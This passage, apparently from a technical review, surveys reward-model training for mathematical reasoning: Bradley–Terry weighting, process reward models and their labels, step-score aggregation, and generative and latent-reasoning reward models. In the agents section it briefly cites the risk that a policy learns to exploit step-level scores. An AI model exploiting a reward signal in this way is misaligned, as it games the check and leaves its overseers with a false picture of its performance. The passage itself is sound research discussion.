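Hong and colleagues found that the length of W stays close to 1 throughout training, so the model has to widen score gaps mostly by moving hidden states apart or by aligning their difference with W. The distance between preferred and rejected answers grew on average during training and also became more varied, with a lengthening tail of widely separated pairs. They attribute poor generalization to the resulting spread in the lengths of the hidden states. They expected the added absolute term in the Eurus loss to make this worse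 by pushing scores further apart, which is hard to reconcile with the term's benefit to Eurus-RM-7B's reasoning score.

Hong and colleagues' remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization (BSR), adds a penalty equal to a constant times the squared average of all scores in a batch. Hidden-state lengths varied less with this penalty, though it isn't obvious why, since a batch with scores of 10 and −10 averages zero and incurs no penalty. They report a gain of more than 5% on RM-Bench over the ordinary loss for an 8-billion-parameter model. A policy trained with the BSR reward model wrote answers 40% shorter and won 7% more often on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general chat.

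When Xie and colleagues tried BSR on Gemma 2B, the reasoning score was 74.40%, a point lower than with the ordinary loss. The two groups used different models and data, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they show that such gains can transfer poorly. An earlier paper, *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024), also found that constraining hidden states helps on unfamiliar data.

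### Is the neglect a lasting limit?

A close pair can outweigh a distant one later in training. Once the model ranks the safety pair correctly with a lead of 3, the pair's prediction error is 0.047, and at a distance of 20 its score-layer gradient is 0.95, less than the 1.245 from A and B. Ten pairs at a distance of 2 can also match one at 20 if they push the weights in the same direction. The imbalance should therefore matter most in short training runs on mixed data. The main results came from short runs of about 310 updates, with 80,000 pairs in batches of 256.

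An experiment by Razin and colleagues suggests that a model can learn fine distinctions from the ordinary loss when its training data doesn't also include pairs of very different answers. They trained a 1-billion-parameter scalar model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. The right and wrong answers were both orderings of the graph's points, so the model couldn't tell them apart by vocabulary or tone. It ranked 98.0% of test pairs correctly. This task is much simpler than checking a proof, but the result counts against any claim that models trained with this loss can't learn from answers that look alike.

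The choice of optimizer may matter too. Xie and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent, whereas developers usually train language models with Adam or a close relative, which scales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. Adam applies this scaling after the gradients from all pairs in a batch are combined, so the safety pair would still outweigh A and B within a batch. But Adam also enlarges updates to weights whose gradients are usually small, and if close pairs depend on those weights, Adam would correct part of the imbalance. The paper has no experiment with Adam.

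NormBT also makes bad labels more harmful. Two answers can be close because one contains a subtle error, or because they are near duplicates and the preference between them is arbitrary. In either case, a pair at a distance of 0.2 gets a weight of 55 when the mean distance is 11. Xie and colleagues acknowledge the risk and remove pairs with identical ratings, which helps only if the remaining ratings are reliable. Pairs labeled by correctness seem better suited to the method, because a fixed check can supply the label however similar the two texts are.

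The largest uncertainty is whether NormBT's advantage holds in larger models. Both base models date from 2024 and have at most about 3 billion parameters, and there seems to be no independent replication or test on a larger model. Skywork-Reward-V2, trained on better data with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, beat its predecessor on RM-Bench by far more than NormBT beat the ordinary loss. Neglecting close pairs may have slowed Skywork-Reward-V2's training, but it evidently didn't prevent the improvement.

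## The view that one score for a whole solution is too coarse

Giving more weight to the pair of solutions A and B makes a model learn more from it, but the label still doesn't show which line of B is wrong. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and it usually learns from labels that identify the faulty step.

Most of the evidence compares process reward models with outcome verifiers rather than Bradley–Terry models. Outcome verifiers learn from a single right-or-wrong label for each solution, but the argument also applies to Bradley–Terry models because a preference pair judges complete solutions too. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) treats preferences between whole solutions as an extension of outcome supervision (training on final results).

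### What a step label adds for solution B

B counts 33 multiples of 3, then 19 multiples of 5, and concludes in its third step that 33 + 19 = 52 numbers qualify. Labeling the whole solution "wrong" doesn't show which step contains the error, so a model could lower its loss by learning to penalize the correct count of 19. Labeling the steps right, right and wrong prevents this by placing the error in the third step. The labels don't explain the error, though, so the model still has to learn that the third step should have subtracted 6.

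Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) argue in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that finding the faulty step is hardest on difficult problems. Most sampled solutions to such problems contain an error, so labeling another one "wrong" adds little information.

The outcome verifier they trained for comparison makes a prediction after every token, and the target is always the label of the whole solution. If A and B share their first two steps word for word, the same tokens have a target of 1 in A and 0 in B. The best prediction for those tokens is the fraction of solutions with that beginning that end in a right answer, which doesn't measure whether the steps are correct.

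A solution with bad reasoning can also pass a check of its final answer. Suppose solution D wrongly counts 20 multiples of 5 and 7 multiples of 15, but the errors cancel and it still reaches 46. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts with doctoral-level mathematics inspect solutions from twelve open language models. Among solutions with the right final answer, the experts found a faulty step in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets of Olympiad-level problems. Correctness pairs built from the hardest problems would therefore have taught a reward model to prefer many flawed derivations, though the rates may be lower for current policies.

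### Human step labels

Lightman and colleagues, working at OpenAI, paid people to label steps as positive, negative or neutral (for ambiguous steps). The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to MATH problems. With neutral steps counted as correct, the training loss is the cross-entropy summed over steps:

loss = −Σ_i [c_i log p_i + (1 − c_i) log(1 − p_i)].

Here c_i is 1 if step i is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and p_i is the model's probability that it is correct. If the model gives B's steps probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, the loss is 1.13, and 0.92 of that comes from the third step. The model computes each probability by applying the logistic function to a score, and the gradients with respect to the three scores are −0.1, −0.1 and 0.6. Training therefore mostly lowers the third score and slightly raises the other two.

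Labelers stopped at the first wrong step, which kept costs down and avoided ambiguous labels. If a solution miscalculates x as 2 and then uses that value without further mistakes, it isn't clear whether the later steps are right. For most of the project, the researchers showed labelers solutions that reached a wrong answer but that the current reward model scored highly, because the model must have misjudged at least one step in each.

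The test used 500 held-out MATH problems with up to 1,860 solutions each, all from a version of GPT-4. With 1,860 solutions per problem, the process reward model's choices were right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an outcome verifier and 69.6% for choosing the most common answer. The gap widened as the number of solutions grew.

This comparison has a confound, which Lightman and colleagues point out. The outcome verifier learned from different solutions, and from about ten times as many. They therefore ran a second experiment with smaller models, in which the large process reward model stood in for the human labelers. Three sets of reward models learned from identical solutions with different labels:

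- step labels from the large model, up to the first error
- one label per solution from the large model, which was "correct" only if it accepted every step
- one label per solution from a check of the final answer

Step labels gave the best selection among 500 solutions at every training set size. The large model's whole-solution labels came second, and the final-answer check came third. The gap between the final-answer check and the whole-solution labels shows the harm done by solutions like D, and the further gain from step labels shows the value of knowing where the error is. This is good evidence for the view, although the large model was itself a process reward model and might label steps better than people do.

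An earlier study of grade-school problems found little difference in final accuracy between the two kinds of supervision. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to the study's small amount of step-level data. The short solutions may also matter, since they have fewer steps where an error could go unnoticed.

### Labels estimated from continuations

The obvious objection is the cost of human labels. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labelers with a language model called a completer. It starts from the end of a given step and writes N continuations, and a check counts how many reach the known answer. The label comes in two versions:

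- soft: c_i = (continuations that reach the right answer) / N
- hard: c_i = 1 if at least one continuation does, and 0 otherwise

Suppose 7 of 8 continuations reach 46 after B's first step, 6 of 8 after its second and none after its third. The soft labels are 0.875, 0.75 and 0. The hard labels are 1, 1 and 0, the same labels a person would give.

The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter completer with N = 8 to label about 440,000 solutions, then trained a process reward model on the hard labels with cross-entropy. For each of three policies, they used the model to select one of 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. It chose correctly 44.5%, 46.0% and 47.0% of the time, compared with 40.4%, 43.7% and 45.3% for an outcome verifier trained on the same solutions. On GSM8K the advantage was only 0.7 to 1.4 points. When the process reward model supplied a reward at the end of each step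 in reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on MATH rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% using the outcome verifier.

The method saves human work but needs a lot of computation. With N = 8, a nine-step solution requires 72 continuations. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes OmegaPRM, which needs less computation because it uses binary search to find only the first error. It tests a middle step, then tests a later step if any continuation succeeds or an earlier one if none does, so a nine-step solution needs about four tests instead of nine.

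*FreePRM* (2025) uses no continuations. It gives every step the label of the final answer and lets the model assign some probability to a third, "uncertain" category, which absorbs part of the noise. In B, a three-step solution, this labels two correct steps as wrong, which is a lot of noise to absorb.

### What the continuations measure

Continuation-based labels can mark a faulty step as correct or a correct step as faulty. After D counts 20 multiples of 5, the completer may recount, find 19 and reach the correct answer, 46. If this happens in even one of eight continuations, the faulty step gets a hard label of 1. On a difficult problem, the completer may fail all eight times after a correct step, which then gets a 0. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) concludes that such labels measure how likely the completer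 is to reach the right answer from a step, when they should measure whether the step is correct.

They tested this with ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which experts labeled the earliest wrong step, if any. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on solutions with an error, where it must identify that step, and its accuracy on solutions without one. A model that called every solution correct would score 0. All four models below started from the same 7-billion-parameter model. Best-of-8 accuracy is averaged over seven benchmarks, on which picking the most common of the eight answers is right 66.2% of the time.

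| Source of step labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Continuations (new data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge (same new data) | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Human labels gave by far the best error detection with the least data. On the hardest problems, the model trained on the new continuation labels found 12.1% of the errors, compared with 29.8% for human labels, and accepted 54.4% of the correct solutions, compared with 86.3%. The low acceptance rate could be explained by the completer often failing after good steps.

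The order in the best-of-8 column is nearly reversed, though the differences are small and no model beat choosing the most common answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that best-of-N selection can penalize a model for detecting errors. If D is among the eight solutions, a model that detects D's errors may pick another solution with a wrong answer, while a model that misses them gets credit for choosing 46. On ProcessBench solutions like D, the model trained on PRM800K located the error 38.2% of the time, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd's data did so 3.8% of the time.

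They keep a solution only if the continuations and a language-model judge agree on where the first error is. This filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions, and training on them worked as well on ProcessBench as training on the judge's labels. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on a filtered dataset reached an F1 of 73.5 and a best-of-8 accuracy of 67.6%.

The 72-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 78.3 for error detection, twice the 38.9 of a scalar reward model of the same size trained to score complete solutions. (To test the scalar model on steps, the researchers scored each partial solution separately.) This much better error detection had almost no effect on the choice of answers. In best-of-8 selection, the process reward model led by only 69.3% to 68.9%. Eight solutions leave less room for a difference than the 1,860 used by Lightman and colleagues, but the result still limits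 how much of the weakness in selection can be explained by whole-solution scoring.

*From Static to Dynamic* (2025) uses soft labels because they keep more information, with the estimated success rate as the target probability in the cross-entropy. Zhang and colleagues found little difference between hard and soft labels before filtering and a clear advantage for hard labels after it. They suggest that a soft label below 1 on a correct step blurs the distinction the model should learn, and that eight continuations give only a crude estimate of the success rate.

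### Minimum, product or last score

Best-of-N selection needs one number per solution, so the step scores have to be combined. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. For B's scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, the product is 0.49 and the minimum is 0.6. Lightman and colleagues found little difference between the two methods, solving 78.2% of problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

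The method of combining step scores matters more for continuation-based scores, because each one already predicts the final result. Suppose a correct solution to a hard problem has scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.95 as it gets closer to the answer. The last score is a sensible estimate, a 95% chance that the solution is correct. The product is 0.33, because it still counts the early uncertainty that later steps resolved. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for models trained on continuations, and the product or minimum for models trained on labels from people or judges.

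But a process reward model used only for its last score is close to an outcome verifier. Using the lowest score can amount to the same thing when it falls on the final step, as it did in more than 40% of solutions for several published models, including Math-Shepherd's. Some of those low scores may be deserved, as a low final score would be for B, but Zhang and colleagues interpret the pattern as a shift from scoring steps toward scoring answers.

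A fourth option is the mean. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) found that it worked better than the minimum or the sum for choosing which solutions to use in reinforcement learning, since it is less affected by one badly scored step and doesn't favor long solutions. This lower sensitivity to a single step would be a drawback in best-of-N selection, where one wrong step can make the answer wrong.

### Ranking steps by future success

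Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, accept that step labels describe prospects and change the loss to suit. They define a step's value Q as the log-odds of reaching the right answer after it. For a capable policy, each further correct step should raise Q, each further wrong step should lower it, and a large gap should separate the two groups. Cross-entropy gives every correct step the same target and ignores this order. Their loss is

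loss = −(1/|C|) Σ_t log [ exp(Q_t) / ( Σ_{q≤t} exp(Q_q) + Σ_w exp(Q_w + ζ) ) ].

Here t indexes the start of the solution, where Q_0 is fixed at 0, and then the correct steps in order. The index w covers the wrong steps, |C| is the number of correct steps, and ζ is a margin. Suppose ζ = 4 and the model gives B's two correct steps values of 0.5 and 1, and its wrong step −3. The loss is 1.79, and it falls to 0.68 if the wrong step's value drops to −6.

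When a solution has one wrong step, the first term of the sum is −log σ(0 − Q_w − ζ). This is a Bradley–Terry loss with margin ζ, in which the start of the solution is preferred to the wrong step. Like the ordinary loss, it is relative, but it compares steps within a solution, and the fixed value of 0 gives the scores a reference point that ordinary preference pairs lack.

Li and Li compared the losses on Math-Shepherd's data with the same 7-billion-parameter base model. The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems.

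| Policy | One attempt (%) | Outcome verifier, best of 128 | Cross-entropy, best of 128 | Ranking, ζ = 2 | Ranking, ζ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 24.4 | 38.2 | 42.0 | 41.2 | 44.6 |
| MuggleMath-13B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 37.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 37.4 | 43.2 | 39.8 | 51.4 | 47.8 |

The 11.6-point gain that the paper highlights, from 39.8% to 51.4% with Llama, is its largest. With the other two policies, the ranking loss did between 2.0 points worse and 2.6 points better, differences about the size of the sampling error with 500 problems. On GSM-Plus, a set of harder variations on GSM8K, it did better in all six comparisons at N = 128, by 1.2 to 4.3 points. The advantage is therefore probably real but usually small.

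The order among correct steps may not be the main reason for the improvement. With ζ = 0, which keeps the order but removes the margin, accuracy was 36.4%, 28.0% and 46.6% for the three policies (on slightly less training data). The first two are well below the cross-entropy results. Forcing the scores of wrong steps far below those of correct ones seems to help most.

In one of their examples, a solution to x = √(11 − 2x) + 4 contains a sign error in step 4. The cross-entropy model's score falls from 0.85 to 0.63 at that step and doesn't go below 0.5 until step 6. The ranking model's score, converted to a probability, falls from 0.48 to 0.004 at step 4.

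### Step scores from outcome labels alone

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) proposes an implicit process reward model, which learns only whether complete solutions are right. Its reward for a solution y is the same kind of log ratio that DPO uses, between the model in training (π_θ) and a fixed reference model (π_ref):

r(y) = log [π_θ(y) / π_ref(y)].

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The log ratio is therefore a sum over tokens, and adding up the terms for one step's tokens gives a score for that step. If B's steps contribute 0.1, 0 and −0.9, its total reward is −0.8, and training adjusts only this total.

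The loss constrains only the sum, so it isn't obvious why the split should show where the error is. Part of the explanation is that a token's ratio can't depend on later tokens. If A and B begin with the same two steps, those steps contribute the same amount to both rewards, so any difference must arise at or after the point where the texts diverge. Solutions rarely share their exact wording, which makes the split less certain in practice.

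The paper reports better results on MATH than its baselines with fewer resources. Cross-entropy on the outcome labels did particularly well. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve the results further. Step labels may be unnecessary, or these may just have been too noisy to help.

PRIME, a 2025 project by Cui and colleagues, uses such step scores as rewards for training a policy. Zhang and colleagues tested two 7-billion-parameter models from that project. The models had F1 scores of 31.2 and 31.3 on ProcessBench, about the same as Math-Shepherd's published model, and accepted fewer than half of the correct GSM8K solutions. Using them for best-of-8 selection gave lower accuracy (61.6% and 62.0%) than taking the most common answer (66.2%). Zhang and colleagues were testing rivals to their own model, and multiplying step scores may not suit scores that come from log ratios. Still,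 these results give little reason to think that outcome labels alone teach a model to locate errors.

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists several other methods that avoid step labels, relying instead on a model's evaluations of its own work or the consistency of its answers. More recent results suggest that step labels still matter. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that its method beat a conventionally supervised process reward model by 9.2% on ProcessBench under the same training conditions, but Zhang and colleagues' January 2025 model, which had far more step-level supervision, remained the strongest overall. A model trained on pseudo-labels did very poorly.

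### Steps in long reasoning

All of these objectives except the implicit one require marked step boundaries during training. Lightman and colleagues trained their policy to put each step on a new line. Zheng and colleagues found paragraph breaks in ordinary solutions too inconsistent to use, because some models wrote many incomplete fragments and others packed several inferences into one paragraph. They had a language model insert new breaks before the experts began annotating. Even then, the experts discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three of up to five annotators agreed on the first error.

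Current reasoning models make this harder because they write long traces that include abandoned approaches and corrected mistakes. Suppose a trace first gives 52, which counts the multiples of 15 twice, and then corrects the answer to 46. Labels that stop at the first error would mark the trace wrong at 52 and ignore the correction. The minimum and the product of the step scores would both stay low despite the correction. The product also shrinks as a trace gets longer. Fifty steps scored 0.98 each give 0.36, while five give 0.90. The solutions in ProcessBench average only five to nine steps, so high scores there don't show that a model can judge long traces with corrections.

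One reply is to score prospects after all, using a continuation-based score. This score can fall at 52 and rise again after the correction, and its last value would reflect the repaired solution. Another reply is to work out which steps the final answer depends on. The graphs in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* show these dependencies, though that paper's reward model gives the whole trace a single score.

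### Other subjects and agents

Nearly all the training data for these models comes from mathematics. Lightman and colleagues tested transfer on 234 questions from recent examinations, with 100 solutions each. The process reward model picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome verifier. It also did better in physics (39 of 45 questions against 35) and chemistry. But these are calculation problems with short answers, so they are an easy test of transfer and don't show how the model would judge a legal argument or a large program.

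Agents, which are language models that act through tools such as web search, seem well suited to step-level scores because they take many actions and each tool call marks a natural boundary between steps. But the steps are hard to label. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes that the correctness of a single action is often not clear-cut, so developers have to estimate it from the eventual outcome. For example, a search that finds nothing useful may still have been sensible to try. These estimates are noisy in the same way as continuation-based labels, and running an agent to the end eight times from every action takes much more computation than doing the same for a mathematics problem.

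The same paper proposes replacing the learned judge with checks that a program can run on each step, derived from the declared input and output types of each operation. These checks need no labels and make no prediction errors. But they catch only errors that the types can express, so they would accept the 52 in solution B because it is a valid integer.

Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026) agree in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* that a reward for the final answer alone is too coarse, because it treats an attempt that fails at the last step as a total failure. But they rejected step-level scores, citing the cost of labels and the risk that a policy learns to exploit the scores. Their reward model reads the whole attempt, reasons about it, and writes a critique and one overall score between 0 and 1. In reinforcement learning, they added 0.3 times this score to a reward for a correct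 final answer.

They trained an agent with 8 billion parameters and tested it on the text questions of GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks that need several tools. Accuracy was 34.0% with the final-answer reward alone and 36.9% with the added score. The percentages fit a set of 103 questions, so the gain would be only three questions. When training also had the agent revise its attempts in response to the written critiques, accuracy reached 43.7%, without any critiques at test time.

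## The view that a reward model must reason before it scores

A process reward model still scores each step in one pass, so it can't redo the arithmetic or try another method. Some researchers think this is the main problem, so they train generative reward models, which write out a check of the answer before scoring it.

### Why one pass may not be enough

A language model computes each hidden state with a fixed number of layers, 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. Calculations that depend on one another have to happen in successive layers, so a scalar reward model can complete only a limited number of them before it outputs its score. Writing out the reasoning removes this limit, because every token the model writes becomes input for its next pass. Given solution B, a model could write that 6 numbers are multiples of both 3 and 5, then that B's total includes each of them twice, and then that the total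 should be 46 instead of 52.

A solution already contains intermediate results, which makes the limit less severe. A scalar model can compare each line with the lines before it, and can do so for many lines in parallel. Confirming that 33 + 19 = 52 should be easy, but noticing that B needs another step is harder because the model has to work out something that isn't in the text. The argument for reasoning before scoring is therefore more convincing for missing steps and wrong approaches than for arithmetic errors.

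### Removing the question

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models compare a solution with the problem at all. A 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 64.4% on four mathematics benchmarks with one attempt per problem. Accuracy rose to 66.5% when a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model chose among 16 attempts, and was still 66.1% when the same reward model saw the solutions without the question.

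Without its question, B contains no mistake, because 52 is the correct sum of its two counts. A reward model that worked through the problem should therefore do much worse than this one did. Apparently the reward model mostly scored how internally consistent each solution was.

But selection had gained only 2.1 points, so there was little gain to lose. With a weaker policy and an 8-billion-parameter reward model, choosing among 8 attempts raised accuracy from 24.8% to 35.2%, and removing the question lowered it to 32.2%, erasing nearly a third of the gain. When Xu and colleagues paired each solution with a question from another problem, accuracy fell to 24.0%, slightly below a single attempt, so the scores do depend on the question when there is one. Solutions also tend to restate the problem, so deleting the question removes only some of the information about it.

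The experiment tested three process reward models and one outcome verifier (the 8-billion-parameter model), all of which estimate correctness. It didn't include a Bradley–Terry model or a generative reward model. The results are therefore evidence that scores given in one pass can depend on internal consistency, but not that writing out a check before scoring would fix this.

### Solving and judging

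If judging a solution requires working on the problem, models that are better at solving problems should also be better judges. *Confidence as a Reward* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two skills in eight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, using accuracy on MATH to measure solving and accuracy on RewardMATH, where a model has to pick the one correct solution out of ten, to measure judging. The correlation was 0.83.

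With eight models, a 95% confidence interval for this correlation runs from about 0.3 to 0.97, so its size is very uncertain. Du and colleagues also measured judging with ordinary language models that had no reward training and wrote no critique. Each model read a solution's working, and the solution's score was the average probability the model gave to the tokens of the solution's final answer. This is close to asking the model to finish the problem from someone else's working, and RewardMATH takes its problems from the MATH test set, so the setup itself produces some correlation.

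The measure also has a weakness. A model that has read "33 + 19 =" in solution B will probably predict 52, even if it would have reached 46 by itself. The most accurate model picked the right solution 40.2% of the time.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did worse still when it judged solutions explicitly. It scored 27.1% with the confidence method, but 16.6% when the score was its probability of answering "Yes" to whether the solution was correct, and 13.3% when it rated each solution with a whole number. Those ratings tended to be high and often tied. A model that can solve a problem doesn't automatically use that ability when it judges solutions, which is a reason to train it to do so.

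### Predicting "Yes" or "No" after a written check

*Generative Verifiers* (2024) keeps the language model's ordinary output layer and takes the score from the probability of a word:

1. The model reads the problem and one solution.
2. It writes a check of the solution.
3. It answers whether the solution is correct, and the probability of "Yes" is the score.

Training is next-token prediction on examples of checks that end in the right verdict. The loss is

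loss = −log p(check | problem, solution) − log p(verdict | problem, solution, check).

For solution B, the training text would be a check that finds the missing subtraction, followed by "No". If the model gives "No" a probability of 0.7 after that check, the verdict adds 0.357 to the loss. Each solution has its own label, so the score is absolute, like an outcome verifier's.

The difficulty is getting good checks to train on. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generative Reward Models* that this method needs full reference solutions during training.

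### Training on the model's own rationales

Mahan and colleagues avoid reference solutions by having the model write its own training text. Their model compares two answers and ends with the letter of the better one. They adapt a procedure called the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR):

1. For each labeled pair, the model writes a rationale and a verdict.
2. The researchers keep the rationales whose verdict matches the label.
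3. They train the model to predict those rationales and verdicts, with the same two-part loss as above.
4. They repeat the process with the improved model.

This simple version didn't improve accuracy on general preference data, scoring 67.4% on held-out pairs compared with 67.8% for the untrained judge. That isn't too surprising, since the model was already likely to write the rationales it trained on, and the loss ignored rationales that had led to wrong verdicts.

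A second version also trains on rationales that led to the wrong verdict. It pairs them with rationales that led to the right verdict and trains on the pairs with the DPO loss. This loss uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but here it compares two judgments of the same answers. Accuracy rose to 73.9%, about the same as that of an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model.

For reasoning, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraInteract, a set of correctness pairs also used to train Eurus-RM-7B. On held-out UltraInteract pairs, the DPO version scored 90.2% and the Bradley–Terry model about 94%. On RewardBench's reasoning pairs, the DPO version scored 87.2%, while the Bradley–Terry model did worse than chance. The untrained judge scored 76.6% on those pairs, and a judge trained to output only the letter, with no rationale, scored 70.8%.

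A result below chance suggests that the Bradley–Terry model had learned some cue from UltraInteract that favors wrong solutions on RewardBench, where right and wrong solutions differ in format. Not every scalar model need do this. Eurus-RM-7B did far better than chance on the same pairs even when trained on UltraInteract alone, although its loss and base model were different. The generative scores also required far more computation because they come from a majority vote over 32 rationales, which added about 5 points on RewardBench as a whole.

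The source of the rationales also mattered. A judge trained on rationales that a model had written after seeing the right verdict did well on familiar data, but did worse than the untrained judge on RewardBench. Mahan and colleagues suspect that the trained judge can imitate such rationales on familiar pairs but writes something different on new ones.

### Reinforcement learning on the verdict

DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1, J1 and Reward Reasoning Model, all from 2025, use reinforcement learning to train the reasoning. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms of the objective. In the pairwise form, the model reads both answers, reasons, and names the better one. The reward is 1 if it names the preferred answer and 0 otherwise. In the pointwise form, which J1 also uses, the model reasons about each answer separately and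 scores it. The reward is 1 if the preferred answer scores higher.

A common training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same input. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model writes eight rationales about A and B, and six correctly choose A. If a correct choice earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct rationale then has an advantage of 0.58, and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.73. Training makes every token in the six correct rationales more likely and every token in the two wrong ones less likely.

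If all eight rationales choose B, the advantages are all zero and the pair has no effect on training. The Bradley–Terry loss instead gives such pairs the most weight. Feng and colleagues argue that verdict rewards fail because they lack this weighting and so treat every pair alike. That isn't quite right for GRPO, which gives the most weight to pairs on which the rationales disagree, but verdict rewards do neglect pairs the model always gets wrong.

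Reward models that reason before scoring don't clearly beat Bradley–Terry models overall. *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results on five benchmarks. A 2024 Skywork scalar model with 8 billion parameters averaged 76.5%, compared with 70.1% for the better of two 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 models and 65.2% for the 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM. On RM-Bench, however, both RM-R1 models beat the scalar model, by 2.7 and 4.2 points. All these models had different training data, so the averages are weak evidence about the training objectives.

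### Reasoning as a hidden variable

Feng and colleagues propose keeping the Bradley–Terry likelihood. A preference label shows which answer won but not the reasoning behind the choice, so they treat the reasoning as a hidden variable and average over the checks the model might write.

Their model judges each answer separately. It writes a check, and the probability of "Yes" to a question such as "Is this response good?" measures how good the answer looks after that check. The answer's strength p is the average of this probability over all possible checks. The probability that the preferred answer wins is then

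P(w beats l) = p_w / (p_w + p_l),

which is Bradley and Terry's 1952 formula, with the average probability of "Yes" as the strength.

Suppose the model writes four checks of A, with "Yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and four checks of B, with 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. The estimated strengths are the averages, 0.7 and 0.4, so A wins with probability 0.7/(0.7 + 0.4), or about 0.64. Strengths of 0.07 and 0.04 would give the same probability, so these scores are still only relative.

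The gradient of the loss −log P(w beats l) is

−[p_l / (p_w + p_l)] · (∇log p_w − ∇log p_l).

The fraction, here 0.36, is the probability the model gives to the wrong choice. It plays the same role as the prediction error in the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

The rest of the gradient raises A's strength and lowers B's. A strength can change in two ways, because it is a sum over checks of two quantities multiplied together, the probability of writing the check and the probability of "Yes" after it. By the product rule, the gradient has one part for each:

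∇log p ≈ Σ_i ω_i [∇log P("Yes" after check i) + ∇log P(check i)].

The weight ω_i is the "Yes" probability after check i divided by the sum of those probabilities over all the sampled checks. For A, the first part makes "Yes" more likely after the checks the model has already written, and the second part makes the model more likely to write the checks that led to "Yes". For B, both parts have the opposite effect. B's weights are 0.5, 0.375, 0.0625 and 0.0625, so training mainly discourages the two checks in which the model approved B and has little effect on the two in which it presumably noticed the missing subtraction.

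For the second part, Feng and colleagues use the weights as rewards in GRPO, so the method they tested approximates the one they derived. GRPO subtracts the average weight, 0.25, from each weight. This makes A's last check, which has a weight of 0.14, less likely, whereas the formula alone would make it slightly more likely.

They trained it on about 16,000 mathematics pairs and tested it on 841 others. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the base model, it scored 85.4%, while reinforcement learning on the pairwise verdict scored 53.7%, barely above chance. The lower score probably reflects the setup more than a general weakness of verdict rewards, because the researchers skipped the usual supervised training that teaches a model the required output format, and they note that formatting errors can push accuracy below 50%. But a published RM-R1 model, which had that training, reached only 55.0%.

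A more informative comparison is with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which scored 77.2% against the new method's 81.6% when both used Llama 3.2 3B as the base. Giving the ordinary model checks that the untrained base model had written in advance raised its score only to 78.1%, so most of the gain came from training the reasoning together with the score. Removing the factor for wrongly ranked pairs lowered the new method's score to 62.1%.

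### LatentRM

*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) also treats the reasoning as hidden, but divides the work between two models. In its method, LatentRM, a generator writes one evaluation of all the candidate answers. A scalar reward model then reads the answers and the evaluation and scores each answer. The scores go into the usual Bradley–Terry formula when there are two answers, and into its extension to full rankings when there are more.

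Let q(z) be the probability that the scalar model gives to the correct ranking after reading evaluation z. Ideally, training would maximize the logarithm of the average of q(z) over evaluations. LatentRM instead maximizes the average of log q(z), which is never larger and so sets a lower bound on the ideal objective. For example, if two equally likely evaluations lead to q = 0.9 and q = 0.3, the logarithm of the average is −0.51 and the average of the logarithms is −0.65.

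Feng and colleagues say that this kind of bound can't be used for hidden reasoning. That is true of their own model, which checks the two answers separately, so the likelihood is a ratio of averages. LatentRM evaluates all the answers together, so its likelihood is a single average and the bound holds.

The gradient again has two parts, which are easier to separate here because each belongs to a different model:

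- The scalar model's weights affect only q(z), so it trains on the ordinary ranking loss, averaged over the sampled evaluations.
- The generator's weights affect only how likely each evaluation is. It trains by reinforcement learning with log q(z) as the reward, minus the average reward for the same prompt.

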